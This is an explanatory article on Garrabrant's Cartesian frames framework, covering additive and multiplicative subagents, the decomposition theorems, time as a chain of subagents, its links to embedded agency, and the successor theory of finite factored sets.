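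The *categorical definition* expresses the two covering conditions through factoring. Let 1 be the dual of ⊥, with one option and one column for each world. Morphisms from 1 to D correspond to D's options, just as morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond to C's columns.

C ◃× D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, and every morphism from 1 to D factors through C.

Factoring here means that the morphism *equals* the composition, as in the general definition, whereas the additive definition only requires the morphisms to be homotopic. Some versions, including the list *cartesian frames definitions*, mistakenly use ≅, which stands for isomorphism between frames, instead of =. A reader pointed this out in the comments on *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, and Garrabrant agreed and corrected some instances, adding that others might remain.

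### Combining the two kinds

A subagent can be neither additive nor multiplicative. Suppose the team in the button game could also dismantle the buttons, which would lead to a new world 2. The team's frame is now D = (0; 1; 2), and we compare it with a player in the original game, K. The worlds in K don't include 2, so K is not a multiplicative subagent of D. K has two distinct columns and D has one, so it is not an additive subagent either. But if the team commits not to dismantle the buttons, its frame becomes (0; 1), and K is a multiplicative subagent of that. Garrabrant's first decomposition theorem says that such an intermediate frame always exists:

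C ◃ D if and only if there is a frame C₂ with C ◃× C₂ ◃+ D.

To prove this, suppose C ◃ D. The general currying definition gives a frame M over D's options with C ≃ D∘(M). Let C₂ be D with only the rows that appear as entries of M. Deleting rows is a commitment, so C₂ ◃+ D. C₂ keeps all of D's columns and every row that appears in M, so C₂∘(M) and D∘(M) have identical matrices, and C ≃ C₂∘(M). Every option of C₂ appears in M, so C ◃× C₂. Conversely, if C ◃× C₂ and C₂ ◃+ D, then C ◃ C₂ and C₂ ◃ D, so C ◃ D by transitivity.

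Garrabrant illustrates the theorem with a group of children who choose between baseball and football. If they choose football, they become a football team, which is an additive subagent of the undecided group. Alice the football player is a multiplicative subagent of the team. She has different options and a different environment from Alice the baseball player, so each needs a separate frame. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, Garrabrant concedes that the decomposition may feel less natural in other cases.

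Unless C's environment is empty, the steps can also come in the opposite order. For each option of D, we add a row to M that produces that option whatever the other players do. The enlarged game reaches every option, so it gives a multiplicative subagent of D, and C is what remains when this agent gives up the added rows. In the button example, K becomes a player who could have dismantled the buttons alone but has promised not to. The same relation between two frames can therefore describe either a member of a team that has made a commitment or a team member who has made one individually.

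### When each agent is part of the other

In the case of the cake and the pie, Alice may choose either dessert or let Bob decide:

| | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

Alice and Bob as a pair have the frame (cake; pie). To see that Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the pair, let X be her three options, Y Bob's two, and Z a single element. The six combinations give only two distinct rows, which form the pair's frame. The pair is also an additive subagent of Alice, because she can commit not to delegate, but her frame and the pair's aren't equivalent.

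A subagent therefore need not be smaller than the agent it belongs to. Alice is a member of the pair and has more options than it does. She isn't weaker either, since she and the pair can each ensure cake and can each ensure pie, and there are morphisms in both directions. The relation C ◃ D means that C's choice can help determine D's, and two different agents can be subagents of each other. Additive subagents come closest to the intuition that a subagent is smaller, at least among finite frames.

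Garrabrant compares Alice's third option to a mixed strategy, which in game theory is a random choice among other strategies. Bob acts like a random bit hidden from the environment. This suggests the informal conjecture that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when we can turn one into the other by something like adding and deleting mixed strategies.

The conjecture fails for infinite frames. In the counterexample, deleting one row changes the frame, and deleting another returns it to its original form. The frame's first column contains only the world z. Each later column has one row with the world x in it and another with y, and both rows contain z in every other column. The first deletion removes the row with x in the second column. The second removes the row with y there, which makes the second column a copy of the first. So the original frame and the frame with one row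 missing are subagents of each other through commitments alone. The missing row cannot be a mixture of the others, because none of them has x in the second column.

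## What the distinction was meant to do for embedded agency and agent boundaries

Garrabrant's interest in subagents came out of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Standard models of an agent leave this out. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, the agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations back, but nothing in the environment can alter the computation that chooses the actions. In the first post of the sequence, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant faults traditional models for treating agent and environment as basic objects with a simple, stable exchange of inputs and outputs. He also faults them for assuming one way of dividing the world into variables and not allowing a switch to another.

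A fixed line between agent and environment raises questions even in ordinary cases, such as whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. Garrabrant instead asks which facts the agent can ensure. A speaker who can ensure a certain movement can also ensure whatever follows from it, so there is no need to choose between the movement and the words.

Game theory allows several agents, but Garrabrant objects that it cannot represent agents that overlap. A team and its goalkeeper can't both be players in one game, because the goalkeeper's choice would count twice. Overlap is common in organisations. *Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a personal assistant who is a subagent of the sales department and of the whole corporation, but not of the finance department.

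*Embedded Agency*, an earlier sequence by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, describes two problems about agents of this kind. Robust delegation is the problem of handing a task to a successor, perhaps a more capable one, that can be trusted to pursue the same goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. Garrabrant recalls that early drafts used "subagent" in the titles of both.

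Additive subagents can be loosely matched with robust delegation, and multiplicative subagents with subsystem alignment. This is an interpretation, since we learn from the remark only that one word once covered both problems. The match is loose because an additive subagent can ensure only what the original agent could already ensure, whereas delegation is hardest when the successor can do more. Delegation can also follow the multiplicative pattern, as when a manager divides a joint choice by handing over one task and keeping another.

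At the end of the sequence, Garrabrant called the framework a significant step forward in talking about agents inside other agents, and said it would not surprise him if it helped clarify subsystem alignment. He said it could also help with reasoning about committees, subcommittees and their members.

### Four ways to change a frame

The operations Commit and External act on the agent's side of a frame, and each has a counterpart for the environment. Assume^F(C) keeps only the columns in a set F. Internal^F(C) uses a division F of the columns into groups. It lets the agent choose the group, while the environment still chooses a column within each group. If rain and sun form separate groups in the umbrella frame U, the walker gains control of the weather, and the frame becomes a single column with the entries ur, us, nr and ns. If they form one group, the frame stays the same.

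| Operation on C | Effect on the matrix | Relation between C and the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | deletes rows | the result is an additive subagent of C |
| **Assume** | deletes columns | C is an additive sub-environment of the result |
| **External** | moves part of the agent's choice into the columns | the result is a multiplicative subagent of C |
| **Internal** | moves part of the environment's choice into the rows | C is a multiplicative subagent of the result |

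Only External and Internal move the line between agent and environment. Commit and Assume leave the line where it is and shrink one side.

Garrabrant uses Assume to recover an ordinary notion of control. An agent controls a property of the world if it can both ensure and prevent that property. If a meteor might wipe out the walker before birth, the walker controls nothing in this sense, because the meteor world m appears in every row. If we assume there is no meteor, the walker controls the umbrella again.

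Making an assumption can also produce a frame that has no subagent relation to the original in either direction. For example, assuming rain in the frame U gives the frame R, in which rain is guaranteed. U is not a subagent of R. R is not a subagent of U either, because every row of U contains a sunny world, which no morphism from R could match.

### The frame between two frames

Garrabrant's second decomposition theorem explains what a morphism has to do with these changes:

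There is a morphism from C₀ to C₁ if and only if C₀ is an additive sub-environment of some frame C₂ that is an additive subagent of C₁.

The frame C₂ pairs the agent of C₀ with the environment of C₁. Suppose C₀ describes a walker who can take the umbrella or leave it, and who faces rain, sun or a meteor. In C₁, the walker looks at the sky first, so she has all four umbrella policies, and she faces only rain or sun. The morphism sends each of the two simple options to itself, and does the same for rain and sun. C₂ has the two simple options and two kinds of weather, so it is U. We get U from C₀ by assuming there will be no meteor, and from C₁ by committing the walker to ignore the sky.

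For the proof, let C₀ = (A, E, ·) and C₁ = (B, F, ⋆), and let (g, h) be a morphism from C₀ to C₁. Let C₂ have rows A, columns F and entries g(a) ⋆ f. Each row of C₂ is a row of C₁, so C₂ is what remains of C₁ after a commitment, up to duplicates. By the morphism equation, g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f), so each column of C₂ is a column of C₀, and C₂ is also what remains of C₀ after an assumption. Conversely, each of the two additive relations gives a morphism, and composing these gives a morphism from C₀ to C₁.

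The theorem makes more precise the idea that morphisms compare agents' strength. C₁'s agent can be stronger because it has more options, faces fewer possible environments, or both.

The theorem also applies to the two housemates. One morphism from the first housemate's frame H to U corresponds to the second housemate leaving the umbrella. Under that assumption, the first housemate has full control of it, and the middle frame is U. The other morphism corresponds to the second housemate taking the umbrella. Under that assumption, the first housemate's choice makes no difference, and the middle frame is equivalent to P, the frame of the walker who promised to carry the umbrella. Together, the two assumptions cover everything the second housemate might do.

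### Later selves as subagents

Garrabrant wanted to derive time from frames instead of building it in, and he uses multiplicative subagents to do it. His example is a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Yosef's options are complete plans, and so are Zoe's:

| Yosef's plan | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe copies first digit | Zoe reverses first digit |
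|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then reverse Zoe** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy Zoe** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| **1, then reverse Zoe** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

In this framework, an agent observes a property if it can make any choice depend on that property. For any two options, the agent must have a third that gives the same worlds as the first where the property holds and the same worlds as the second where it doesn't. Yosef cannot observe Zoe's digit in this sense. To match "0, then 0" when Zoe picks 0 and "1, then 0" when she picks 1, he would need an option whose first digit depends on hers, and he has none. He can still take her digit into account when he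 chooses the third digit.

Externalizing the first digit captures this difference. The rows fall into two groups of four, and an option of the new agent picks one row from each group, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 options. The operation produces eight columns, but once the first digit is fixed, copying it is the same as choosing that digit, so only four distinct columns remain, one for each combination of the first two digits. The frame has gone from 8 by 4 to 16 by 4, so the later Yosef has twice as many options, but he can no longer control the first digit. His options are all the ways to make the third digit depend on the first two, so he can observe Zoe's digit.

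Garrabrant represents a moment by a partition of W that groups together the histories that agree up to that moment, so later partitions are finer. Externalizing each partition gives a chain of frames in which every later frame is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier ones. Along the chain, the agent never gains control of a property and never loses the ability to observe one. Each frame describes the agent from its moment onward. To isolate what the agent does between two moments, we can take a sister of the later frame in the earlier one.

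Garrabrant contrasts this with an additive view of time, in which time eliminates possible worlds instead of distinguishing them more finely. When Yosef picks 1, we delete the top four rows, which leaves four rows and two distinct columns. If Zoe then picks 0, we also delete the column for 1, and Yosef can choose only between 100 and 101. This final frame isn't a subagent of the original, because 100 depends on Zoe and no plan of Yosef's could guarantee it from the start. Every later self is a subagent on the multiplicative view. On the additive view, a later self who has only made a choice is still a subagent, but one who has learned something may not be.

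Garrabrant considers the multiplicative view better motivated and calls it updateless, a term from decision theory for agents that choose policies without discarding the cases they could now rule out. The later Yosef with 16 options, for example, still has a plan for a number that begins with 0. "The same agent later" therefore has two meanings in the theory. After a commitment, the later agent is an additive subagent, but in Garrabrant's preferred account of time, it is a multiplicative one.

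### Choices without goals or probabilities

A Cartesian frame can treat something as an agent even if nobody would call it one. In Rohin Shah's example, the atmosphere either traps sunlight or doesn't, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does, and cool if neither does. This is a valid frame with the atmosphere as its agent, although Shah chose the example because the atmosphere shouldn't be modelled as one. The atmosphere is also a multiplicative subagent of the atmosphere and ice sheets taken together. The subagent relations compare boundaries that somebody has already drawn, and can't be used to test whether either boundary encloses an agent.

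Shah warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. He also notes that frames, which describe agency from the agent's perspective, take free choice as fundamental and so don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws.

Other researchers look for the boundary in the structure of a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) mentions a cut in a graph and a Markov blanket (a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside) as candidates, and argues that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. For instance, we might or might not count a stick as part of the person holding it. Even the optimal policy of a system that learns from rewards can depend on which boundary we choose. This supports Garrabrant's decision to allow many frames, but his matrices give no reason to prefer one boundary to another.

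Cartesian frames don't represent goals, which is a larger gap for subsystem alignment. In the button game, a player who wants to destroy the Earth and a player who wants to save it have the same frame. *Cartesian Frames* asks whether the values of a group's members agree with the values of the group, how much misaligned members reduce the group's ability to act, and which members matter most. We can use the definitions of subagents to identify the members and the group, but answering these questions requires a theory of what each of them wants.

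The paper's most developed case for the framework concerns group rationality. The independence thesis is the philosophical claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Some earlier work on the thesis counted a group as rational if all its members succeeded, and gave the group no actions of its own. In a Cartesian frame the group is an agent with options, so we can hold it to the same standard as its members. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences over one fixed set of alternatives, whereas in this framework a team's options can be quite different from those of any member.

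This is still a proposal for research. To say that an agent maximises expected utility, we would need to add probabilities over the environment's options as well as utilities. According to the paper, utilities should be easier to add.

Garrabrant describes logical uncertainty as a major open problem for the framework. Someone who hasn't worked out the trillionth digit of π is uncertain about it, even though only one answer is logically possible. A frame begins with a set W of possible worlds, and it isn't clear what W should contain when the agent cannot yet tell which worlds are possible.

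### How much detail the worlds contain

Both subagent relations also depend on how finely W describes the world. Suppose a function p sends each detailed world in W to a coarser one in V. Applying p to every entry of a frame over W gives a frame over V. If C was an additive or multiplicative subagent of D, it remains one after p is applied to both frames. The proof replaces the function f in the committing or externalizing definition with f followed by p, and *Cartesian Frames* notes that applying p preserves biextensional equivalence.

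The reverse fails, as the button game shows. If the worlds record only whether the Earth survives, both players have the frame K. Every frame is an additive and a multiplicative subagent of itself, so each player is a subagent of the other in both senses. If the worlds record who pressed, one player's options cannot fix what the other does, so there is no morphism between their frames and neither player is a subagent of the other. Coarsening W therefore creates both subagent relations between two players who may be unrelated.

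What an agent can observe likewise depends on what the worlds record. Garrabrant imagines an AI that must decide whether a number is prime, and whose computer may get hot. If the worlds record only the number and the answer, the AI can observe whether the number is prime, since it can base its answer on that. If they also record the temperature, the AI may not be able to observe this, because no option gives an answer that depends on the number while keeping the computer as cool as a fixed answer would.

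A claim that one agent is part of another is therefore incomplete until we specify W, the set of possible worlds. This suits Garrabrant's aim of moving between descriptions, but it makes the relations alone less likely to reveal how a real system is organised, because a coarse enough W can make almost any two frames equivalent.

### Reception and later work

Shah welcomed the framework because people in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the boundary around an agent without a good way to formalise it. Cartesian frames let them compare different boundaries and gave "subagent" a precise meaning. One of Shah's tests for a foundational theory is whether its key results make sense without esoteric notation, and he thought the sequence did very well on that test. He named one exception, the general definition of a subagent, which he found so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary.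 He did explain teams and commitments, but as two separate ideas. That counts somewhat against Garrabrant's view that they are primarily one concept, though a definition can be hard to explain and still be right.

One reader of the sequence began to formalise its results in higher-order logic, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and found that the frames over W are too numerous to form a set. If they did form a set, each of its subsets could serve as the options of some agent, so there would be at least as many frames as sets of frames, which Cantor's theorem rules out. The reader asked whether finite frames would be enough. Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, since he had mostly imagined finite cases, but that an extension to random strategies might require infinite ones. A finite version would also exclude his examples of inequivalent frames that are additive subagents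 of each other.

Garrabrant was unsatisfied with Cartesian frames when he finished the theory, and he moved on to a successor, finite factored sets, which he discussed in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. Cartesian frames were supposed to derive notions such as time from something more basic, but the theory assumed a function from pairs of options to worlds, and he came to think that this function also needed to be derived. In particular, he wanted to explain what it means to vary the agent's part and the environment's part independently.

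A finite factored set is a finite set together with a list of questions about its elements, where every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. For the 32 strings of five binary digits, the questions could be what the first digit is, what the second is, and so on. The agent and environment no longer have a special status, since each corresponds to a question or a combination of questions.

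Garrabrant carried over the general definition of a subagent, which Shah had left out. The requirement that every morphism from C to ⊥ factor through D becomes the condition that D *screens off* C from the world. This means that once we know D, we learn nothing more about the world by learning more about C. His example is a team whose internal discussions affect the world only through the team's official output.

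The new condition is symmetric between C and the world, so the two can trade places. Garrabrant acknowledged that something might have been lost in the translation. Filan found the swap strange and asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would prevent it. Garrabrant saw no good reason to add a restriction, because he was trying to build a theory that didn't require that choice. He also said he felt more confused about how to define agents than he had before factored sets.
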